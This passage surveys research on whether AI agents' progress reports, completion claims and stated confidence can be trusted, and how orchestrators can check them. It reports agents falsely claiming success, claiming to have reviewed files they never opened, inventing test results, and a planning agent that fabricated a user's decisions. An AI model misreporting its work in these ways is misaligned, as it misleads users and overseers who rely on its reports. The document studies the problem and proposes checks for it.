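In another StageIF experiment, the models reported completion more often although no more work had been done. The meeting had again been moved without the participants knowing. Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the remaining step and, at the same time, added a field to the last tool result that assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine deployments.

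A model might report "completed" here because, with no tool and no responsibility for the remaining work, it has nothing left to do. The word fairly describes the model's own share and is false only of the user's request. Subagents in a pipeline are normally in this position. The fixer has no deployment tool and knows that the deployer will take over, so its "completed" may mean that the code is ready, while an orchestrator could read it as meaning that customers are getting correct invoices. A status request should therefore specify which piece of work it covers.

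The two changes were made together, so the 58-point rise can't be attributed to either one alone. A follow-up with eight deployments varied them separately and found that removing only the tool increased false completion in all eight. Removing the tool also made the models report more often, and some of the extra reports were correct.

### Letting a tag decide when to stop

In the trial of stopping rules from the first section, agents completed 40.8% of tasks when the runtime relied on a model-written marker and 53.8% when it stopped at the first turn without a tool call, with 576 runs under each rule. Under the marker rule, only 1.6% of runs ended because of a false claim of completion. Far more ended because the agent omitted the marker, usually while it was asking the user a clarifying question and still had work to do.

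Results varied widely around the average. One small Qwen model completed 2 of 72 runs under the marker rule and 51 without it, but a larger Qwen model did 25 points better with the marker. Two deployments accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended because the marker was missing.

The marker version had extra instructions, and its runtime gave the agent no chance to repair an omission, so the 13-point difference is between two whole configurations. Wang and colleagues also say the difference is not evidence that the wrong tags in τ²-bench cause tasks to fail.

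In a third configuration, the runtime decided from environment state whether to continue and prompted the agent again if work remained. This configuration completed 81.1% of tasks when the prompt told the agent to fill gaps with default values, and 40.8% without that instruction. The 40-point difference means the stopping rule alone can't explain the 81.1%. A replay better isolates the rule's effect by applying two stopping rules to the same 336 recorded runs. Stopping on environment state gave 164 correct endings, compared with 114 when stopping on the model's marker.

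### Percentages and time remaining

Many interfaces ask for a percentage instead of a stage, although most tasks have no true percentage to compare it with. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they can't measure the accuracy of progress estimates directly, so they examine how making the estimates affects performance. They had agents on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, estimate their progress before each action. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one example, the agent estimated its progress at 80% because it thought a colour was already selected when the page only listed it as an option.

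They also studied three small Qwen models that were trained only on task outcomes and had to estimate their progress as a percentage at every step. If the estimates tracked progress, they should have been lower on average in failed runs than in successful ones, but the averages differed by less than 2 points for every model. The smallest model's estimates rose in a nearly straight line with the number of steps, whether the run was succeeding or failing. The largest model's estimates usually stayed the same for at least half of the steps.

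Ma and colleagues then trained the models to reassess each step after the run was over, and the gap between successes and failures grew to between 6 and 32 points. This is promising as a training signal, but it doesn't show that live progress reports improved, because the reassessments use information about how the run ended. Even afterwards, one agent mistook a T-shirt for the dress shirt the customer wanted and reported 100% progress.

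Results look much more favourable in an older study, *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024), which had an agent operating Android apps summarize at each step what it had done so far. Over 40 tasks, human annotators accepted 87.4% of the summaries and 97.3% of the agent's judgements about whether the task was done. Part of the contrast arises because a summary of past actions is easier to get right than a stage or a percentage, and because "not done yet" is the correct answer at most steps. The annotators also judged from what they could see, whereas the τ²-bench scoring replays the environment. Still, the result is a reason to ask an agent what it has done before asking how far along it is.

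Progress can be measured numerically in some robot tasks, where a recorded demonstration divides the work into ordered steps. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models that can read images a demonstration and one picture from partway through the same recorded run, and asked what percentage of the task was complete. The models were observers, so they did not have to judge their own work. They could often tell that a task was unfinished but estimated the percentage poorly, and several gave only a few round or extreme values. GPT-5 ranked the stages of a task well when the demonstration was a series of pictures (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect order) and much less well when it was a list of written steps (0.56).

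One remedy is to base the percentage on a list of steps. A prompt in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) has the model list completed and remaining steps and calculate the percentage from them, so that one finished step out of three gives a value between 33 and 66. A reader can then see where the number came from, but the prompt also lets the model merge, split and reorder steps as it goes, and merging two remaining steps raises the percentage even if no work has been done.

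Agents' time estimates are no better. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long 68 short tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o's estimate afterwards was 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. Six tasks and two older models are limited evidence, but the explanation applies more widely: a model has no clock unless the runtime supplies one, and its speed depends on hardware it can't observe. The runtime can time every task and use those records to forecast how long later tasks will take.

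### Using a report from the middle of a task

When a report is missing, it is safest for the orchestrator to record the stage as "unknown". Carrying the last stage forward hides the gap, and treating silence as failure throws away good work, as the marker rule did. The runtime can then check the environment, or ask the agent separately what stage it has reached and record the answer as a self-report. If a report contradicts the environment, the environment should take precedence. The 820 repeated false completions suggest that arguing with the agent about it wastes money.

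For anything the orchestrator acts on, it can replace the percentage with milestones that ordinary code can test. For the invoice bug, they might be:

| Milestone | What the runtime checks |
|---|---|
| The bug is reproduced | A new test of the rounding fails on the original code |
| The fix works | The same test passes on the changed code |
| Nothing else broke | The full test suite passes on that same version |
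| The fix is ready to hand over | A build of that version exists |

Someone other than the fixer should write the list of milestones before work begins, so that the fixer can't shorten it along the way. Each result should also include the version of the code it applies to. In the original example, the fixer edited its files after the last test run. If versions had been recorded, that edit would have automatically invalidated the second and third milestones, and the orchestrator would have seen that the fix still needed testing.

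One milestone may take a minute and another a day, so reaching three out of four doesn't mean that 75% of the work is done. While the fixer is still reading code to find the bug, there may be nothing to check, just as the τ²-bench replay couldn't separate gathering information from being ready to act. For that period, an orchestrator can show the elapsed time and the most recent tool calls, and limit how long it lasts. If it needs firmer evidence, it can ask for an intermediate product, such as the failing test or the name of the faulty function, and check that.

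The case for milestones is an inference from how the other reports fail, and someone has to write the checks for each kind of task. That effort makes most sense where a wrong reading could cause serious problems, such as before the orchestrator cancels a rollout or starts a second one. The agent's own tag is often enough for a dashboard line that nobody acts on.

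## Judging a report that the work is done

A false completion report can do more damage than a wrong progress tag, because an orchestrator usually starts the next step when it reads "done". Checking the environment state and the transcript can reveal a false report. Suppose a fixer agent reports that it has corrected how a shop rounds invoices. If the environment state shows that the shop still rounds them incorrectly, the report is a false success. The report is an overclaim if the transcript shows that the fixer didn't do the work it describes.

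A report can fail one of these tests and pass the other. In the original example, the fixer wrote that all tests passed, although its last test run had three failures. That is an overclaim whether or not the code works. If the final edit happened to be right, the shop rounds correctly, and the orchestrator has received a working fix along with an invented test result.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a study that interferes with websites' responses to an agent, describes the opposite case. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received a forged success message, and declared the run finished without checking the order's status. Its transcript supports its report, but the return never went through.

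Sometimes only one test is possible. A code review changes no files, so only the transcript can show how much of the code the reviewer read. If a remote agent hides its transcript, as A2A allows, only the environment state can be checked.

### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in 9,876 runs from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, covering eight models and three kinds of customer service. The benchmark compares the final environment state with the one the task called for, and by this measure 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, while an apology or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

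| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

616 failed runs ended with a false claim of success. A hand check of 100 messages labeled as false claims confirmed 92. The ambiguous messages leave more room for error, since counting them all as false claims would raise the overall share from 36% to 56%.

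The share varied even more between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the two Claude models at 30–35%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that in these runs it reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Newer versions have since replaced all eight models, so the range is more useful than any single value.

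The telecom figure suggests that letting the customer check the work may reduce false claims. In that domain, the simulated customer can operate the phone, see whether it works, and object before the agent closes the conversation if there is still no data connection. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only τ²-bench domain where the customer can check the result this way, and it supplied just 15 false successes. Its tasks and tools also differ from those in the other two domains. Its agents may also hand more customers over to a human, which the phrase lists count as an admission. Ambiguous wording can't account for the whole gap, because the telecom figure would be only 21% even if all the ambiguous telecom messages were false claims.

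### How much a completion claim is worth

These counts can go straight into the formula from the first section. If the agents also claimed all 8,146 of their successes, the share of completion claims that were true is

$$\frac{8146}{8146 + 616} \approx 0.93$$

An orchestrator that assumed every run succeeded would have been right 82% of the time. Runs reported as done succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than that. In airline and retail, 78% of all runs succeeded, compared with between 88% and 89% of those reported as done. In telecom, over 99% of the runs reported as done had succeeded.

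The choice of model can matter more than this average suggests. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks. If it misreported failures as rarely as GPT-5.2 did, "done" would be right 97% of the time. At the Qwen model's rate, it would be right 84% of the time, barely better than the 80% you would expect without reading the report.

Advani sorted only the failed runs, so nobody knows whether the agents claimed every success. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, measured claims in both successful and failed attempts. An agent ends an attempt by calling a function with a yes-or-no success claim, and a separate verifier, whose verdict the agent can't see, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Three agents made 75 attempts each. The best succeeded 55 times and claimed 54 of those successes. It also claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures, so 95%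 of its success claims were true. The other two succeeded 37 and 34 times and claimed 36 and 30 of those successes, but they also claimed success in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failures, so about 73% of each agent's success claims were true. The assumption that agents claim nearly all their successes held up fairly well here, although the numbers are small.

Agents misreported far more of their failures in another set of robot tasks. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex ended 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes by claiming completion, usually without looking at the scene again. They often already had evidence of the failure. A fresh judge that saw only the last camera images the agent had received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Notifying the agent when an individual action failed lowered the share of misreported failures only from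 87.5% to 81.2%. A task can fail even when every action succeeds, for example if the robot puts the wrong object in the box.

A completion signal carries no information if an agent sends it every time. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested six agents that read web pages as text. Four of them ended 99–100% of runs with the completion action, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used the action in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of their completion claims, respectively, were still false. The tasks were deliberately hard variants, so these error rates mostly reflect low success rates. They can't be compared directly with the robot percentages above, which are shares of failures rather than shares of claims.

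Advani also reports that agents claimed success in 75.8% of failures on a second benchmark, AppWorld, which consists of tasks in personal apps. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from 2023 and 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. It also covers only the failed runs of two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail" in their status field. Advani left out two other designs because they wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Any system with a status field is worth checking for this, since a field that has never recorded a failure may be unable to record one.

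In the AppWorld runs, agents misreported 88.2% of their failures at the easiest level and 70.1% at the hardest, whereas the formula assumes that this share is the same on easy and hard work. If current models behave similarly, "done" is slightly less reliable on easy work, and slightly more reliable on hard work, than a single average rate implies.

### Claims to have read everything

Subagents are commonly given reviews to do, and a false report about a review is hard to notice because the reviewer was supposed to be the check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of such reports. It has five scenarios: a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work. In each scenario, the agent is given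 between 100 and 519 files and asked for a one-page brief that includes how it scoped its review.

The prompts do not pressure the agent to lie, and nothing prevents it from finishing. For the eight proprietary models, the files also fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The test also included four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

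A program then searches the tool results in the transcript for lines that occur in only one file. If any such line appears, its file counts as touched, whether the agent or one of its subagents read it. If a run leaves any files untouched, an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another agent's work, compares the agent's report with the list of those files. The judge decides whether the agent claimed to have read everything, admitted that it hadn't, or didn't mention the gap, which counts as an omission.

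Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, either through an explicit false claim (52.8%) or through an omission (27.5%). How it misled depended on the model:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
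| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

A report can hide a gap in the work without containing a false statement. About two thirds of Grok's reports on incomplete reviews did not mention the gap, yet a check that looked only for false statements would pass most of its reports. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. Other reports made plainly false claims. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

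An orchestrator might hope that a claim of a complete review at least means the agent read most of the files. Smyth and colleagues found that agents which had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often as agents which had read nearly all of it. The claim was also wrong more often than right. Even if the agents claimed a complete review in all 366 runs that did touch every file, only 366 of 775 such claims were true, or 47%. (In a further experiment, making agents delegate the reading raised their coverage but didn't make them more open about the gaps that remained.)

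### What an incomplete review misses

Each scenario contains one to four planted defects, such as a payment service that stores full card numbers. Smyth and colleagues counted how many of these defects were missing from the agents' final reports. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, agents that didn't mention that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%, and agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

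Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Their reports were still more useful to an orchestrator than a false claim of completeness. In one report, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The orchestrator could send a second agent straight to that folder.

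An agent can truthfully report that it covered every file and still miss defects it should have found. It may have seen only one line of a file it touched, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines. The agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to recognize it had appeared in the agent's context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Even a careful reading can miss an error. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, and in some runs it approved the proof after restating that step in its correct form. The model may have reconstructed the familiar argument from memory instead of checking the one it was given. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

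Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably elicit the behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary reviews. They developed the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against it. Five scenarios is also a small sample, even if each one is run many times.

The definition of "touched" is lenient towards the agents, so an agent that overclaimed had not seen a single distinctive line of at least one file it said it had read. The LLM judge is a less reliable part of the measurement. It gave the same verdict on all eight attempts for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it is consistent but not that a person would agree with it. When its verdicts varied, they mostly differed on whether a report was an explicit overclaim or an omission, so the combined figure of 80.4% is more reliable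 than the separate figure for either category.

Omissions are also more debatable than explicit overclaims. An agent asked for a one-page security brief might sensibly search for risky patterns instead of reading 100 files, and its report would not mislead a reader who never expected a full reading. But the prompts asked how the agent had scoped the review, so an answer that didn't mention the unread files was at best incomplete.

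### Reports from real coding work

Developers who use coding agents encounter false reports in ordinary work, not only in tests designed to elicit them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

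The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, for example by declaring a task finished too early. This is a share of complaints, not sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 per 100 sessions, and a single session can contain several. The percentage was higher for agents that developers run from the command line (26.66%) than for agents in a code editor (20.36%).

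Over the period studied, the overall rate of such episodes fell while the share involving inaccurate self-reports grew. That share could have grown without false reports becoming more common, if other kinds of problem declined faster. The method finds problems through developers' objections, so it misses false reports that developers believed.

Finding those cases requires sampling reports instead of complaints, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They took work reports from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions logged with developers' consent. For each of 435 reports, one author compared the agent's claims with the transcript up to that point, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

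A single wrong detail puts a report in that group, even if the agent finished the main task. In one case from the same study, an agent created four to-do files as requested but reported that pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when they had risen to 10. Yang and colleagues caution that 37% describes their sample and isn't an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took at most one report from each session, and developers who opt in to logging tend to be early adopters who work in public repositories.

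*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a much stricter standard to the same collection. It defines overselling as giving the user a materially more favourable picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports. A case counts as severe only if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code running in production. An LLM judge, with a second model challenging each severe finding, found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

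The two results are compatible, because 37% is the share of reports with any unfaithful claim and 1.8% is the share of sessions with a severe one. Which matters more depends on what an orchestrator does with the reports. If it passes every detail on as fact, minor errors will accumulate. If it mostly uses them to decide whether a release is safe, the severe cases matter more, and 1.8% is still about 18 in every 1,000 sessions.

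An invented report can become an instruction. In one severe case, a planning agent had to interview the user and write the answers into a file that later agents would treat as settled. Its question tool was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. The agent invented a choice each time, then saved the choices as the user's decisions. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember being asked anything.

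### When a true observation supports a false claim

Agents often back a false report with something that did happen. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result listed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

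An observation concerns a particular thing, in a particular version, under particular conditions. It supports a claim only if the claim is about the same thing, version and conditions, and a short report tends to leave out exactly those details. "Healthy" was true of the old version, and nothing in the word showed which version it described. Other cases in the study went wrong in similar ways:

| What happened | What the agent reported | Where the two came apart |
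|---|---|---|
| 225 tests passed and a push succeeded | The work was done | The push went to a different repository from the one the requested change was in |
| A fix reached its branch | The fix was already in the pull request | The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed |
| A plugin started in 19 ms with a mock client | The plugin should start normally | The test left out the real services, and the plugin hung when the user tried it |
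| The default search limit rose from 100 to 20,000 | The user would now see all the findings | The interface still asked for 100 |

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded the point. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In the largest group (110 claims), the agent promised complete results when a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. The agent misreported an observation itself, such as a number or the outcome of a check, in only 13.3% of the claims. The proportions may differ for errors that nobody noticed, since every case in this collection is one where a user objected and the agent admitted the error.

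If false reports in a pipeline have a similar mix, checking that the cited evidence exists would catch only a minority of them. The fixer could attach a real log of tests passing on the right version and still be wrong, if the tests used a single currency and the shop sends invoices in several. Before calling the deployer, the orchestrator would also have to compare the cases the tests cover with the invoices the shop sends.

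In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, a person had to notice the mismatch. Dealing with it then took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). Some of that time went into finishing work the agent had already reported as done.

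## Using an agent's stated confidence

An agent can attach a number to its completion report, such as "done, 90% sure". An orchestrator could then deploy a fix reported with 95% confidence and send one reported with 60% to a reviewer. For this to work well, the numbers should have two properties, though they can have either without the other. Calibration means that the numbers match how often the work succeeds, and discrimination means that good work gets higher numbers than bad work.

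### Calibrated and still useless

Suppose the fixer reports on ten patches (changes to the code). It states 90% confidence that each of five patches works, and three of them do. It states 60% confidence for each of the other five, and two of them work.

Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, here 75% − 50%, or 25 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the reports into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of reports:

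$$\text{ECE} = \frac{5}{10}\,|0.6-0.9| + \frac{5}{10}\,|0.4-0.6| = 0.25$$

The two values are equal because the fixer is too confident in both bins. If its confidence were 30 points too high in one bin and 30 points too low in another of the same size, its overconfidence would be zero and its ECE would be 0.30.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and a confident mistake costs the most:

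$$\text{Brier} = \frac{3(0.1)^2 + 2(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.305$$

Here is the same fixer next to two others that produce the same ten patches but report differently:

| What the fixer states | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 50% for every patch | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% if the patch works, 98% if it doesn't | +0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

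The fixer that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and beats the first one on three of the four measures, but an orchestrator can't use its reports to choose which patches to review, and no correction to its numbers would change that. The last fixer is terribly calibrated, yet a threshold of 98.5% would separate its correct patches from its incorrect ones without error, and past results are enough to correct its numbers.

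### Estimates for a hundred coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task needs changes to 107 lines in about four files. A separate agent on the same base model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and the project's history but couldn't run code or tests.

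Before the coding agent started work, this estimator had only the task description and the code. During the work, it also had the agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt telling it to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Stated before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
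| Stated after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Stated after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. All three models have newer successors, so the size of the gap may have changed. The estimator also wasn't the agent that wrote the patch, so the results apply most directly to a reviewer that shares that agent's base model.

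Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimator put the chance of success at 45% and named the main risk, that the coding agent might not know the exact name of an option in the browser's engine. After seeing the patch, the estimator judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

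The difference in AUROC between estimates made before and after the work is not statistically significant. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three models did better before the work, but this would happen about one time in eight even if neither kind of estimate had an advantage. Seeing the finished patch did not clearly improve the estimates.

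Combining the two estimates again affected discrimination and calibration differently. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of each pair, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best values in the study for those models, but both models also had their worst calibration error.

### Falling confidence during the work

Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of the work, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. An orchestrator might stop a run early after such a fall to avoid the remaining cost.

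The average confidence estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within about 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence dropped a little further in the successful runs (46 points) than in the failed ones (38 points), so stopping the runs with the largest drops would have discarded good work.

Claude's average stated confidence was 10 points above the true success rate halfway through the work and 10 points below it at three quarters, so it must have been almost exactly right somewhere in between. But its AUROC was 0.52 at both points, which means its confidence barely distinguished successes from failures. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on, but it had only 22 successes, so this rise is uncertain.

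Stated confidence also depends heavily on what the estimator sees and how the prompt words the question. The Claude estimator averaged 17% when shown three quarters of a run and 61% when shown the finished patch. An orchestrator shouldn't apply one threshold to estimates from different prompts.

### Asking for bugs, or just rescaling

The bug-finding prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. This alone doesn't show that the reviewers found more faults, because anything that lowers every estimate improves calibration when most patches fail.

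To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 and 12 points respectively, so the prompt only made the reviewer more pessimistic overall. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual success, corrected the overall level of the estimates better. It cut calibration error to 0.01 when applied to the neutral reviewer's estimates. (The error may be higher on new tasks, since the paper does not state whether the tasks used to measure it were separate from those used to fit the curve.) Because the curve is increasing, it keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58.

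For the other two models, the prompt may have added real information. Estimates fell more for failed patches than for working ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude, though neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). One of the failed patches added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The neutral reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that a later function would drop the field from the output.

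The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the neutral review. For GPT, a fitted curve provides the same correction as the bug search at almost no cost, once someone has collected enough tasks with known outcomes.

### Routing work by confidence

Suppose an orchestrator receives 100 patches, of which 35 work, as with GPT-5.2 Codex. It accepts any patch with a stated confidence above 80% and sends the rest to review. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the estimator only ever states 85% or 61%, which average out to the 73% in the study:

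| Stated confidence | After recalibration | Working patches | Faulty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 42% | 21 | 29 |
| 61% | 28% | 14 | 36 |

These counts give an AUROC of 0.58. The orchestrator accepts 50 patches, 29 of them faulty. If it had picked 50 at random, it would have accepted 32 or 33 faulty ones, so using the confidence scores avoids only three or four.

Recalibration replaces 85% with 42% and 61% with 28%. The average is now correct, and ECE falls from 0.38 to zero. But each patch stays in its group, so if the orchestrator lowers its threshold to 40% to accept some patches again, it accepts the same 50 as before, including the 29 faulty ones.

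Recalibration does help the orchestrator decide whether to accept any patches without review. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always finds the fault, while deploying a faulty patch costs 4. Skipping the review is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below one in four, which means confidence above 75%. With the original numbers, the orchestrator reviews 50 patches and deploys the other 50 unreviewed, 29 of them faulty, for a total cost of 50 + 29 × 4 = 166 units. With the recalibrated numbers, no patch reaches 75%, so it reviews all 100 at a cost of 100 units, saving 66 units by no longer using confidence to choose which patches to review.

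### When confidence ranks work well

Other studies report much better discrimination. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that take many web searches to answer. The agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the five models and three benchmarks, and never below 0.74.

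The scores were still badly calibrated at the end, with an ECE of 0.34, but they would help an orchestrator decide which answers to retry. When Li and colleagues treated every final confidence below 90% as a failure, 88% of the flagged answers were wrong, and the rule caught 76% of all wrong answers. On those averages, 62 of every 100 answers would be wrong. The rule would flag about 53 answers and accept the other 47, of which roughly 15 would be wrong.

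Stated confidence predicted success only at the end of a run. Halfway through, AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and a threshold of 90% flagged nearly every run. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, which happened at least once in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks. In one run, an agent looking for a former headmaster reported 70% confidence in a search approach that it abandoned two steps later and that had no bearing on its final answer. Restarting the task when final confidence was low, and telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps than making it pause and reflect whenever its confidence dipped.

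On a set of command-line tasks, three of the models reached 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. This may be because Li's agents had run commands and seen the output, while Kaddour's estimators could only read. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap.

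Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that stated confidence is useful for ranking work but needs recalibration before it can be read as a probability. The paper covers five models on shopping, household and website tasks. When GPT-5.1 was simply asked for its confidence, its final scores had an AUROC of 0.86 on the shopping tasks and 0.85 on the household tasks, but its confidence was too high throughout.

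On the website tasks in the same paper, however, the same model and prompt gave an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Testing the score only on shopping tasks would not have revealed this problem. Changing the prompt so that the agent could see its earlier confidence statements raised the AUROC to 0.71.

One score in the paper multiplied the confidence values from every step and reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 on the household tasks. Matsnev then replaced the agent's confidence with random numbers and still got 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result, so the score mostly reflected the number of steps, which can be counted without asking the agent anything. The paper defines the score as a geometric mean, which should largely cancel the effect of length, so the published values probably come from a plain product.

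Asking an agent for its confidence may also make it worse at the task. Average task success was 28.6% with the plain request, 27.8% when the agent also saw its earlier confidence, and 27.0% when it had to rate how clear the user's request was as well. Those differences are small, but on the website tasks GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% with the first prompt to 19.2% with the last. Asking a separate agent for the estimate, as Kaddour and colleagues did, avoids this but requires another model call.

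### Rewarding accurate confidence in training

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small Qwen model attempt each task in a household text game several times and state its confidence at every step. When an attempt ended, each of its steps earned a reward based on the Brier score:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

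Here $c$ is the stated confidence, and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent earns the highest average reward by stating the confidence it actually has. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, and stating 90% earns 0.43.

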